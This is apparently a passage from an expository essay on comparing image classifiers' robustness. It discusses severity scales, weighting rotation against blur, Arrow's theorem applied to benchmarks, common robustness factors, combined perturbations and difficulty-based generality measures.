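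Another possible basis for a scale is how damaged a picture looks, which Hu and colleagues also used. Shen and colleagues used a measure called visual information fidelity, or VIF, which estimates how much of the visible information in a picture a corruption leaves intact. Their severity is

v = max(0, 1 − VIF).

Shen and colleagues applied corruptions with randomly chosen settings, calculated the visible damage v for every picture, and grouped pictures with equal values. They then fitted a smooth curve that could only fall and took the area under it from v = 0 to v = 1, which counts every degree of visible damage equally. They add that other weights may suit a particular use, such as more weight on heavy snow for a system in the Arctic.

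On this scale, ImageNet-C's frosted-glass and motion blur pictures each covered only a third of the range from 0 to 1, whereas the new test sets covered about 95% and 97%. These gaps affected the rankings. On ImageNet-C's pictures with Gaussian noise, a ResNet-50 trained only on pictures repainted in the style of paintings beat one that had also trained on ordinary photographs, but it lost over the full range. ImageNet-C had almost no noisy pictures with v below 0.5, so it barely tested mild noise.

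Changing to this scale can put two pictures with the same software setting into different groups. A system that dominates at every setting might therefore not dominate at every value of v. As Shen and colleagues acknowledge, the scale doesn't cover geometric changes, so rotation has to stay in degrees, and there is no guarantee that 60 degrees of rotation is comparable to 4 pixels of blur.

Shen and colleagues also collected answers from 7,718 people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. No network in the study matched the average person's accuracy over the whole range, and the biggest gap was for blur. In LAION-C, a year later, the best model roughly equalled the best person on three of the six distortions and was far ahead on the other three. The two studies used different distortions and gave people different viewing times, so comparing their results doesn't measure progress directly.

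### Easy and hard pictures

A severity curve averages over photographs that differ in difficulty. Suppose half of A's test photographs are easy, showing large objects in plain view, and half are hard, showing small or partly hidden ones. When the photographs are upright, A is right on 95% of the easy half and 65% of the hard half. At 60 degrees, it might be right on 95% and 49%, or on 87% and 57%. The curve would show 72% in either case, but in the first, tilting the camera 60 degrees would not reduce accuracy for someone who photographs only large objects in plain view.

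The mix of images in a test set can greatly affect a robustness curve. Michaelis and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN on COCO, which contains everyday scenes, and on Cityscapes, which contains street scenes with many small objects. Its scores on uncorrupted images were almost the same, 36.3 and 36.4. With the same corruptions, it retained 50.2% of its score on COCO and 33.4% on Cityscapes. The training data also differed, so object size may not fully explain the gap.

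Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022), in *Not a Number*, give a general argument for separating such factors. If an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 navigation trials and a tester adds 1,000 trials with the goal straight ahead, its success rate could rise to about 95%, even though the agent is no better at navigating. The paper proposes labelling each test case with features that should make the task harder, such as fog for a self-driving car, and features that should make no difference, such as the colour of an obstacle. In these terms, blur resembles fog because it removes information, while rotating an ordinary photograph is closer to changing the colour of an obstacle.

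Burnell and colleagues analysed 68 entries to a 2019 competition in which agents moved around a simulated arena. They used 99 simple tasks in which the agent had to fetch a reward, and recorded the reward's size, its distance and whether it was in front of the agent or behind it. For each agent, they drew a grid with reward size on one axis and distance on the other, and filled each cell with the success rate. Two agents with similar overall success had quite different grids. One did well with large, close rewards and poorly otherwise, while the other succeeded and failed with little pattern. The second agent also did much better with rewards on its left than on its right, although the side should have made no difference.

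The features also improved prediction. When Burnell and colleagues predicted new results from each agent's overall success rate, they were wrong 33.6% of the time, compared with 20.6% for a decision tree that used the three features and the agent's identity. Part of this gain may be specific to the competition, whose tasks covered the features unevenly. A grid shows only two features at a time, so it can miss effects that depend on three, such as rain that matters only in fog and heavy traffic.

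A tester could make a similar grid for A, with blur width on one axis and the size of the object in the photograph on the other. Averaging over the cells would give a score that didn't depend on how many photographs of each size the test set contained. The tester should not define "hard" photographs as the ones A got wrong when they were sharp, because A would then start at 0% on the hard photographs and 100% on the easy ones, and blur could only raise the first score and lower the second.

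### The information in wrong answers

Wrong answers can also differ in how much information they carry. Suppose two systems are both 80% accurate on ten equally common classes. One confuses each class with only one other, such as cats with dogs and buses with lorries, while the other spreads its mistakes evenly over all nine wrong classes. An answer from the first system carries 2.6 bits of information about the true class, and one from the second carries about 2.0, because a wrong answer from the first still narrows the possibilities.

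Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Rate-Distortion Signatures of Generalization and Information Trade-off*, use such patterns to compare people with 18 vision models. For each system and condition, they count how often each class received each answer. From these counts they infer a cost for every possible confusion, with frequent confusions generally costing less. They then calculate the least information that any system would need to keep its average cost at or below a level D:

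R(D) = min I(X; Y), over all ways of answering whose average cost is at most D.

X is the true class, Y is the answer and I is mutual information, the quantity measured in bits above. Allowing more serious mistakes reduces the information needed, so the curve falls. Caglar and colleagues summarise the curve by its typical slope, β, and its curvature, κ, which they define as the variance of the slope along the curve, so κ is zero for a straight line.

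They applied this to twelve kinds of perturbation, including rotation and blur. Most groups of models had steeper and more curved trade-offs than people. CLIP, a network that learns from pictures with captions, did not differ significantly from people in accuracy (the gap was 2.5 points), but it differed clearly in both β and κ. Differences between families of models remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Training on several kinds of noise made networks more accurate than people and brought their slope close to the human one, but moved their curvature past the human value.

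The study is a preprint, and its measures are harder to interpret than a severity curve. The whole trade-off curve is calculated from the answers under one condition, so a high κ at a blur of 2 pixels doesn't mean that accuracy will collapse at 3. If two models are equally accurate and smooth degradation matters, Caglar and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the lower κ, but a severity curve would be more direct evidence of smooth degradation. They also say that the results may depend on how they estimated costs and class frequencies, and that the tests covered only one set of perturbations and 16 classes. For now, the method is most useful for finding differences that accuracy misses, which someone can then examine in the confusions themselves.

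### Training on something like the test

Any of these criteria can mislead if a system was trained on the test perturbation. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and to say so if they do. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that leaving out the exact corruptions isn't enough. They trained networks on pictures made by overlaying several altered copies of the same photograph. Geometric alterations, such as small shifts, made the networks much better under motion blur, while colour changes brought no such gain. Overlaid shifted copies look a lot like motion blur, even though nobody had blurred the training pictures.

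Mintun and colleagues then tested 512 combinations of nine alterations. They used a network's internal representation to measure how close each combination could come to each of the 15 corruptions, taking the closest of 100,000 random samples. For 12 of the corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error rate was above 0.6, so networks generally made fewer errors on corruptions that resembled their training pictures. A few similar examples were enough in a test with a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, where the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it. When the researchers chose new corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, training methods designed for robustness lost much of their advantage, though some still helped.

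Networks trained on images from the web have a similar advantage, though nobody planned it. Li and colleagues searched LAION, a huge collection of such images, and easily found corruptions like those in ImageNet-C, including blur. They therefore designed distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles that are themselves photographs. They also trained a large vision transformer on images with these distortions to check that the task was possible.

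| Test pictures | Before the extra training, % right | After, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| Photographs rebuilt from tiles | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Covered with image patches | 24.6 | 67.4 |

The two versions of this network are nearly tied on clean pictures but over 40 points apart on two of the distortions, entirely because only one was trained on distorted pictures. A's lead under rotation could have the same cause. If A's developer had trained it on tilted photographs, A would still be the better choice for the boat, where the camera will take tilted pictures. But its rotation curve would be weak evidence of how well it handles perturbations that weren't in its training.

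## Comparison across dimensions

A is more accurate than B at every angle tested but less accurate at every width of blur. Within each dimension the comparison is clear, but neither system dominates the other across both. Judging which is more robust overall requires an inter-dimensional comparison, in which someone decides how to weigh A's lead under rotation against B's lead under blur.

No fact determines how many degrees of rotation equal a pixel of blur. Matching the two perturbations by lost accuracy gives different conversion rates for the two systems. A blur of 1 pixel lowers B's accuracy by 4 points, about as much as a rotation of 6 degrees. It lowers A's by 14 points, which is more than A loses over the whole 60 degrees of rotation. A tester could instead call a rotation and a blur equally severe if they lower people's accuracy equally. That convention is reasonable, but a developer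 who doesn't care how well people would do has no reason to adopt it.

Meertens and colleagues face the same difficulty with awareness, which they define as a system's ability to process, store and use information in pursuit of its goals. They propose five provisional dimensions (spatial, temporal, metacognitive, agentive and self-awareness) and assess each one separately instead of asking which system is more aware overall. They also sort comparisons by the kinds of system involved: one system in several configurations, systems of similar design, systems of different design, and artificial systems alongside people or animals. Each kind of comparison can be intra- or inter-dimensional. A and B would count as systems of similar design, which Meertens and colleagues consider relatively easy to compare because much the same tests suit both. That makes it easy to draw up their profiles but doesn't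 determine which profile is better.

### Weights, baselines and the number of dimensions

The simplest way to combine the two dimensions is a weighted average. If rotation has weight w and blur has weight 1 − w, the averages from levels 1 to 4 give

A: 75w + 50(1 − w) = 50 + 25w

B: 55w + 70(1 − w) = 70 − 15w.

A leads when w is above 0.5 and B leads when it is below. The tie at 62.5% therefore depends on giving the two dimensions equal weight.

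Some scoring methods set the weights less openly. ImageNet-C's corruption error divides a system's errors by those of a baseline, so that a corruption that is hard for every system doesn't dominate the average. A is wrong on 25% of rotated photographs and 50% of blurred ones, and B on 45% and 30%. With a baseline that is wrong on 50% under rotation and 80% under blur, the scores are

A: (25/50 + 50/80)/2 = 0.56

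B: (45/50 + 30/80)/2 = 0.64.

Lower scores are better, so A leads. If the baseline's error rates are reversed, to 80% under rotation and 50% under blur, A scores 0.66 and B scores 0.58, so B leads. Dividing by the baseline's errors ranks the systems in the same order as weighting each dimension by the inverse of those errors. Rotation's weight is 0.62 with the first baseline and 0.38 with the reversed one.

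Real benchmarks also leave the choice of baseline open. Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet for ImageNet-C, while Yin and colleagues used their own network with standard training for the CIFAR-10 version. That network was wrong on 27.3% of pictures under Gaussian blur but only 10% in fog, so dividing by its errors makes an extra error in fog count 2.7 times as much as one under blur. Averaged over these two corruptions alone, the errors of their noise-trained and high-pass networks are nearly tied, at 24.5% and 23.7%. Dividing each error by the baseline's before averaging gives 1.79 and 1.25, which makes the high-pass network look far better.

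The way a tester counts dimensions can also change which system has the higher average, even if the systems themselves stay the same. Suppose the tester lists Gaussian, defocus and motion blur separately, and each system scores the same on all three. A's average over four dimensions is (75 + 3 × 50)/4 = 56.25%, and B's is (55 + 3 × 70)/4 = 66.25%. If the tester instead lists only one kind of blur but separates clockwise and anticlockwise rotation, and each system scores the same in both directions, A averages 66.7% and B 60%.

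*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early account of ImageNet-C, argued that progress on the benchmark should indicate general gains in robustness because its corruptions are so varied and numerous. Having many corruptions does make it harder to do well by handling just one. But four of the 15 corruptions are blurs and none are rotations, so the benchmark would still favour B.

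A partial remedy is to avoid near-duplicate corruptions. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* cites findings that training on camera shake helps with defocus and vice versa, and that robustness to one kind of noise is closely related to robustness to others. It suggests choosing corruptions for which robustness is not too strongly correlated, which would keep a tester from counting the same weakness more than once. However, the amount of overlap depends on the systems tested. In Yin and colleagues' networks, training on noise raised accuracy under Gaussian blur but lowered it under motion blur, so the two blurs were not duplicates for those networks. After removing duplicates, the tester still has to decide how much weight to give each remaining dimension.

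The range of severities tested also acts as a weight. If the rotation test stopped at 30 degrees and the blur test did not change, B would average 67.5% and A 63.5%, because the rotation test would leave out the larger angles, where A's lead is greatest.

### Weights taken from expected use

If the system has a known job, the weights can be based on the conditions it will face there. Suppose 60% of the photographs taken on a boat are tilted, spread evenly over the four angles, 10% are blurred, spread evenly over the four widths, and 30% are neither. A would label 0.6 × 75 + 0.1 × 50 + 0.3 × 80 = 74% of them correctly, and B 64%. For a camera on a fixed pole with a poor lens, the proportions of tilted and blurred photographs might be reversed. A would then label 61.5% correctly, and B 71.5%. Each average is the share of photographs that the user can expect the system to label correctly. If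 some mistakes are more serious than others, the user can also weight them by seriousness.

*Vote'n'Rank* (2022) applies a similar idea to benchmarks with many tasks. It points out that a plain mean treats scores on all tasks as the same kind of quantity, and offers eight other ways to combine results, some of which rank systems by a user's own preferences.

The expected share is reliable only to the extent that the test resembles the real pictures. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) cites several studies in which robustness to artificial changes did not carry over uniformly to natural ones. It uses networks' responses to artificial corruptions to help choose which pictures to photograph again under altered physical conditions for the real test.

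A more basic limit is that weights based on a particular use can only show which system is better for that use, such as A for the boat and B for the pole. People who ask which system is more general usually want an answer that doesn't assume a particular use, so the weights have to come from somewhere else.

### Ranking only where the weightings agree

We can sometimes rank two systems without settling on exact weights. The economist Amartya Sen worked out a version of this idea in 1970 for adding up people's welfare when nobody knows precisely how one person's gains compare with another's. In his example, Nero enjoys playing his fiddle while Rome burns. Total welfare falls at every exchange rate between Nero's pleasure and the other Romans' suffering that isn't absurdly favourable to Nero, so we can conclude that it fell without knowing the exact rate.

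Sen's rule ranks one option above another only if all admissible weightings agree. The result is a partial ordering, in which some pairs may be unranked. If everyone agrees that rotation deserves a weight between 0.6 and 0.9 on a boat, A ranks above B. If they agree only that the weight is between 0.3 and 0.7, neither ranks above the other.

Being unranked is different from being tied. If A became 1 point more accurate in every altered condition, it would win under equal weights, 63.5% to 62.5%. Under the wider range of weights, 0.3 to 0.7, the pair would still be unranked, because B would lead at any weight below 0.475.

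The rule can also rank systems when neither dominates. Suppose another system, F, averages 74% under rotation and 69% under blur. It dominates neither A nor B, because it is 1 point behind A on rotation and 1 point behind B on blur. But F scores higher than A whenever rotation's weight is below 0.95, and higher than B whenever that weight is above 0.05. Anyone who gives each dimension at least a tenth of the weight should therefore prefer F to both.

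If every weight from 0 to 1 is admissible, one system ranks above another only if its average is at least as high on both dimensions and higher on one. Listing blur three times, with equal results, then doesn't change the ranking. This rule is safe but leaves many pairs unranked. A narrower range of weights lets us rank more pairs, but people can dispute the range just as they disputed the weights. They may still find it easier to agree that a weight of 0.95 is too high than to agree on 0.55.

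### Treating dimensions as voters

The tester can also avoid exchange rates by ignoring the size of each lead, ranking the systems on each dimension and combining the rankings as votes. A ranks first on rotation and B ranks first on blur, so the vote is tied at one to one. If the tester lists three kinds of blur separately, B wins three to one, so the result still depends on how the dimensions are counted.

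The best-known result about combining rankings is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply it to benchmarks by treating performance measures as voters and models as candidates. With at least three models and two measures, no method can accept every possible combination of rankings, always return a consistent overall ranking, and also satisfy these conditions:

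- If every measure ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how the measures order X and Y, and not on any other model.
- No single measure always decides the result.

The theorem requires three models, so it doesn't apply to A and B alone. A simple majority vote between two models meets all the conditions, and here it results in a tie.

With three models, majority voting can produce a cycle, in which most measures rank A above B, most rank B above C, and most rank C above A. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from HELM MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects with results for 23 older language models. On formal logic, the three measures ranked three of the models as follows.

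| | Accuracy | Speed | Brevity of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Middle | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Worst | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Averaging the ranks avoids circular rankings, but a third model can then affect the order of the other two. In high school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 among 15 models. When the researchers added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5 moved above Claude 3 Opus. They found such reversals in 44 subjects.

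The same thing could happen to A and B. Each has an average rank of 1.5, coming first on one dimension and second on the other. If a third system scores 65% under rotation and 40% under blur, it falls between A and B on rotation and last on blur, so A's average rank stays at 1.5 and B's worsens to 2. If the third system instead scores 40% under rotation and 60% under blur, B wins. In each case, the added system is worse than the winner on both dimensions, so A's developer could win the comparison by entering a weaker system that beats B on rotation.

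Gordienko and colleagues also describe work by Zhang and Hardt (2024), who treated the tasks in a benchmark as voters and used Arrow's theorem to show a trade-off between diversity and stability. The more the order of the models varies from task to task, the more the overall ranking can depend on which other models are included. Adding rotation to a benchmark of blurs would test more kinds of perturbation, but might make the rankings less stable.

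How often majority voting gives a consistent ranking depends on the measures. It did so in 93.65% of the 198,702 combinations of models, measures and subjects that Gordienko and colleagues checked, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. It always did so with three measures of accuracy, which nearly agree anyway, and did so 80.84% of the time with one measure of accuracy plus speed and length. With an odd number of measures, the ranking is always consistent if the models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Robustness tests might have this structure if systems could be ordered from those that rely on fine detail to those that rely on coarse detail, with each perturbation favouring one part of the order, but this would need to be checked.

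When no consistent ranking exists, Gordienko and colleagues recommend a shortlist, the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside the group. In OpenML, another collection they tested, majority voting gave a full ranking on 40 of 80 datasets. On another 21, one model beat all the others, but the rest had no consistent ranking. On 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist was smaller than the full set of models. For A and B, the shortlist would contain both.

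Some researchers prefer to report only the part of the order that the results support. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024), a paper on methods for finding the best settings of a function, notes that most benchmarks still aim for one complete ranking despite Arrow's theorem. It adds that results can be combined after all if a method uses the extra information in continuous measures instead of rankings alone. Accuracy is such a measure, and a weighted average of accuracies never produces a circular ranking or lets a third system affect the order of the other two. But the weights still have to be chosen. A and B are therefore hard to compare because of the missing exchange rate, which is a problem even with two systems, and not because of Arrow's theorem.

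### Whether robustness has a common factor

If systems that stay accurate under one perturbation usually stay accurate under the others, pairs like A and B will be rare and the choice of weights will seldom matter. Psychologists developed the idea of general intelligence from a similar pattern, in which people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others.

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for such a pattern in 39 image networks. Accuracies on eight robustness datasets were all highly rank-correlated, meaning that the datasets put the networks in similar orders. Much of this could be because better networks do better on everything, so the researchers predicted each robustness measure from ordinary ImageNet accuracy and kept only the variation that accuracy didn't explain. They then ran a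 principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of measures that account for the most variation. To see how much would arise by chance, they shuffled each measure's values among the networks and repeated the analysis. Only the first component accounted for more variation than expected by chance.

This is evidence that networks with equal ImageNet accuracy differ in some systematic way. It is weaker evidence that they differ in overall robustness, because a single component can also describe a trade-off. If every network lay between A and B, gaining on rotation exactly as it lost on blur, one component would account for all the variation. Distinguishing overall robustness from a trade-off requires checking whether the measures rise together along the component or move in opposite directions. Also, 39 networks may be too few to reveal smaller components, and none of the eight datasets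 tests image rotation alone.

Clean accuracy can account for much of an apparent common factor, as another result in the same study shows. Average robustness had a correlation of 0.73 with how well a network learned new tasks from a few examples. After Djolonga and colleagues subtracted ImageNet accuracy from the robustness score, the correlation fell to 0.12. For two systems with the same clean accuracy, only a correlation that remains after this kind of adjustment is informative.

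The amount of training is one likely source of a real common factor. When Djolonga and colleagues trained a large network on up to 13 million pictures instead of 1 million, and for ten times as long, its errors fell by 20 to 30% on most of the robustness datasets. They also pasted cut-out objects onto natural backgrounds, varying one property at a time, and found that more training data made accuracy more even across rotations, positions and sizes. If A had simply trained on much more data than B, it would probably lead under blur too.

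But the study also found a trade-off when it compared two ResNet-50 networks that rescaled numbers between layers differently. The network with group normalisation did better on small objects, and the one with batch normalisation did better on large objects. Such a design choice can improve one ability and weaken the other, whereas extra data tends to improve both.

Work on training methods from the same period found more such trade-offs, such as the one between Yin and colleagues' noise-trained and high-pass networks, which had nearly equal accuracy on clean pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compared training on random noise with training on adversarial attacks. Adversarial training did better on all the blurs, but its advantage varied across corruptions, and the paper concluded that exposing a model's failings requires a broad set of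 tests.

More recent evidence is also mixed. *STAMP* (2026) proposes a score that predicts how well a network will do on shifted data without using any of that data. Across 27 networks, the score's rank correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.756 for changed contrast to 0.929 for changed brightness, with a mean of 0.876 over ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. If one score tracks accuracy on two corruptions closely, those accuracies must also track each other to some extent. With correlations r₁ and r₂, the correlation between the two accuracies is at least

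r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

For contrast and brightness this gives at least 0.46, and for two corruptions at the mean value it gives at least 0.53. So the corruptions have something in common, although part of it may again be clean accuracy. The list also does not include rotation.

Leinberger's (2026) master's thesis, *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, covers a wider range of changes. He used a video game engine to make one set of pictures of objects with different viewpoints, materials, lighting, backgrounds and fog, and a second set with the objects in plain coloured plastic. He then compared how these sets and 13 existing ones ranked image networks. The rank correlations ranged from 0.485 to 0.941. The plastic objects gave almost the same order as the ObjectNet photographs but a noticeably different order from ImageNet-C, which had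 the lowest correlation. He didn't remove the effect of clean accuracy, so the agreement among equally accurate networks could be lower.

DINOv2-L and DINOv3-L, two of the best networks in the thesis, are a little like A and B. Both learned from unlabelled pictures, and they scored 38.6% and 38.3% on the whole first set. The table gives their percentage accuracy on parts of that set, with averages calculated from the thesis's figures.

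| Test pictures | DINOv2-L | DINOv3-L |
|---|---|---|
| Front view, original material | 43.8 | 44.4 |
| Four other viewpoints | 29.8 | 35.3 |
| Five other materials | 31.8 | 30.2 |

DINOv3-L is ahead when the viewpoint changes, and DINOv2-L is ahead when the material changes. But there were only 160 pictures for each viewpoint or material, so DINOv2-L's lead on materials is about 13 pictures out of 800 and could be due to chance. A's and B's 20-point leads in opposite directions are much larger.

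*CNS-Bench* found that the ranking of image classifiers changed with the kind of shift and, for some shifts, with its strength. It treated two models as equal if the margins of error around their accuracies overlapped, so the changes in ranking are less likely to be due to chance. However, one network, VMamba, had a fairly general advantage. It outperformed convolutional networks and transformers across the benchmark, although their ImageNet accuracies were comparable.

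These results suggest that a common factor helps when choosing among very different systems, since a large network trained on a lot of varied data will probably do better on most perturbations. It is much less reliable for systems that are equally accurate on clean pictures. If one of those systems is better under blur, a tester has some reason to expect it to be better under noise, but little reason to expect the same under rotation.

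### Photographs that are both rotated and blurred

A camera on a rolling boat may tilt and blur the same photograph. The table for A and B covers rotation and blur separately, so it doesn't give their accuracy on photographs with both. A scores 76% at a rotation of 30 degrees and 54% at a blur of 2 pixels. There are several simple ways to guess A's accuracy when both apply.

| Rule for guessing | A | B |
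|---|---|---|
| Take the lower of the two scores | 54% | 60% |
| Subtract both losses from 80% | 50% | 52% |
| Multiply the shares of clean accuracy retained | 51% | 54% |

All three put B ahead, but A's real score could be higher. The lower score is right if every photograph that A gets wrong when it is rotated is also one it gets wrong when it is blurred, and the combination adds no new failures. Subtracting is right if each perturbation makes A fail on different photographs and, again, the combination adds no new failures. The separate curves don't show whether either condition holds.

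Losses can also be far larger than any of these rules predict. For example, a classifier might be able to recognise an object from either its outline or its texture. If a strong rotation makes the outline useless and a strong blur makes the texture useless, the classifier can still score 80% under either perturbation alone by using the other cue. Both severity curves are then flat, but on photographs that are both rotated and blurred, the classifier has neither cue and can only guess.

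Something similar might happen to A and B. If A relies on texture and B on outline, each may still use the other kind of evidence as a backup. Blur would weaken texture and rotation would weaken outline, so applying both would weaken each system's main evidence and its backup. How much accuracy each system loses would depend on how good its backup is, which the separate tests measure only in part.

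Adding a second perturbation sometimes improves a network's accuracy. Random noise changes neighbouring pixels independently, so a mild blur averages much of it away. A network that is sensitive to noise may therefore do better on a noisy photograph that has also been blurred.

The order of the changes can matter too. Gaussian blur is the same in all directions, so apart from effects at the edges and between pixels, rotating and then blurring gives the same picture as blurring and then rotating. Motion blur has a direction, so the order can change the result. Adding horizontal motion blur to a photograph and then rotating it by 90 degrees makes the streaks vertical, while rotating it first and then adding the blur leaves them horizontal.

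*Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) tests networks on combinations of six changes: altered contrast, Gaussian blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, a 90-degree rotation and a swirl. It trains the networks on unaltered pictures and on pictures with one change each, then tests them on 160 combinations of two to six changes. Different orders count as different combinations, so there are 30 ways to apply two of the six. A network that has only learned each change separately can do well on the kinds of pictures it trained on and still fail on the combinations.

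A test can also combine perturbations by accident. The public ImageNet-C files are JPEGs, so each picture has been compressed as well as altered by the corruption it is labeled with. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* found that models were more accurate on several corruptions when the researchers applied them directly, without JPEG compression, even though the difference in the images was hard to see.

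Meertens and colleagues describe a similar interaction between abilities rather than perturbations. In a study of warehouse robots, researchers varied how precise a swarm's information about box locations was and how much information its robots had about their own faults. The swarm was not most efficient with the most information of both kinds, so researchers could not find the best configuration by improving each kind separately.

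To predict how A and B would do on the boat, a tester would need a grid of the five levels of rotation by the five levels of blur. The existing results fill 9 of its 25 cells, and the other 16 combine both changes. The tester would then weight each cell, instead of each dimension, by expected use. Full grids soon require too many tests. ImageNet-C has 75 single conditions, but pairing its 15 corruptions at every severity would add 2,625 more, even without counting the different orders in which each pair can be applied. For a known use, the tester can reduce the number by first photographing a few hours of real conditions, then testing only the combinations that appear.

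## Generality defined by difficulty

A and B remain unranked across rotation and blur because nobody has a neutral way to weigh these perturbations against each other. A measure based only on the pattern of a system's own successes and failures might not need weights. Hernández-Orallo (2018) looked for such a measure in *I.G* and began by asking which of two agents is more general. He uses "agent" for anything that performs tasks, whether a person, an animal or a program. Both agents average 0.8 over five tasks, but one scores 0.85, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75, while the other scores 1 on four tasks and 0 on the fifth.

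A common factor like the one psychologists find in mental tests doesn't measure how general an individual is, because it describes how results vary across a population. Two people can have the same score on that factor even if one performs evenly across tasks and the other always fails at one kind of task.

### Low variance as a definition

Intuitively, the even agent is more general. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, captures this intuition because it is 0.002 for the even agent and 0.16 for the other. If generality were the reciprocal of variance, the even agent would score 500 and the other 6.25.

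In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) reject this definition using another pair of agents. Each agent attempts six tasks of four questions and gets 15 of the 24 questions right, an accuracy of 0.625. The first agent gets two or three questions right in every task. The second gets all four right in three tasks, three in another, and none in the last two. The variances of their task scores are 0.016 and 0.203, so the first looks far more general.

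But sorting the same 24 questions by subject instead of by task reverses the impression. The agent with even results is wrong on every question in one of the four subjects, and it fails about as often on easy questions as on hard ones. The agent with uneven results is reliable on easy questions and fails on difficult ones, as one would expect of a competent agent with limited ability. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues add that using variance means treating a score of 0.75 on one task as equal to 0.75 on any other, which is rarely justified, and assuming that all the tasks are about equally difficult.

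Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, lists further problems. An agent that scores 3, 3, 2 and 3 has a quarter of the variance of one that scores 6, 6, 4 and 6, although the pattern is identical. An agent that fails at everything has no variance and would count as perfectly general. If every answer is either right or wrong, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers, so it gives no information beyond the average. A and B each have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on the unaltered photographs, regardless of which ones they get wrong.

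Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, use pocket calculators to illustrate what variance does not capture. We would not call a calculator general if it could multiply only even numbers. An ordinary calculator is general at multiplication even though it fails on numbers too long for its display. Both calculators fail on some problems, but the ordinary one fails only on problems above a certain difficulty.

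Their own measure is the reciprocal of the variances within each level of difficulty, added together:

1 / Σ σ_h²,

where σ_h² is the variance of the agent's results on tasks of difficulty h. An agent that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it has no variance at any level, so its generality is infinite. They designed the measure for graded scores such as those in video games, but it also works for right and wrong answers. If the five angles of rotation are the levels of difficulty, A scores 1.10 and B 0.91, which is the order most people would expect.

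The order is partly luck, though, because the variance p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, and B's score is lowered by its accuracy falling to around that level. If B's accuracy had dropped to 0% at every angle above zero, its score would have been 6.25, well above A's. The formula would also give infinite generality to an agent that solved every hard task and no easy ones, because it measures how consistent results are at each difficulty, not whether the agent solves the easier tasks.

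### Capability and spread

Hernández-Orallo's definition, introduced in *I.G* and developed in the 2021 paper, does include this check. The definition starts with the agent characteristic curve, which plots the agent's average success ψ(h) on all tasks of difficulty h. Success runs from 0 to 1. If severity counts as difficulty, a severity curve is an agent characteristic curve.

An agent's capability is the area under the curve:

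Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond has a capability of 5. The area has to be finite, which is a problem if an agent can guess, because its success rate then never falls to zero. Hernández-Orallo suggests either setting a maximum difficulty or counting a task as accomplished only if the agent succeeds at it at least, say, 70% of the time.

Two agents can reach the same area in different ways, and the first moment detects this by multiplying each success by its difficulty:

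M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh.

M/Ψ is the average difficulty of the tasks the agent solves. For a perfect step, with success on everything up to C and failure on everything beyond, the capability is C and the average difficulty of the solved tasks is C/2, so M = C²/2. No curve with the same area has a smaller moment, because success can't exceed 1 at any difficulty and the step already has all of it as far to the left as possible. Therefore 2M − Ψ² is zero for a perfect step and positive for any other curve. Its square root is the spread:

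S = √(2M − Ψ²).

Generality is 1/S, which is infinite for a perfect step. The square root puts spread in the same units as difficulty.

The table compares three agents, each with a capability of 2, on difficulties from 0 to 4. The last column gives a normalised version of generality.

| Agent | Ψ | M | S² | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 2 and nothing beyond | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
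| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Solves nothing up to 2 and everything beyond | 2 | 6 | 8 | −1 |

The normalised version is useful because raw spread depends on the units of difficulty. If difficulty runs from 0 to q, the squared spread is Ψ(q − Ψ) for a flat curve and 2Ψ(q − Ψ) for a reversed step, the worst case. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use these values to fix a scale from −1 to +1, with 0 for a flat curve. Their printed formula can't be quite right, because it takes the square root of a quantity that is negative for every curve better than flat. Without the root, it becomes

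γ = 1 − S² / (Ψ(q − Ψ)),

which gives the intended values in all three cases. Taking the root of the quantity's size and then restoring its sign would also give them. That would change the numbers in between but not the order of any two agents, so the choice doesn't affect which of A and B ranks higher.

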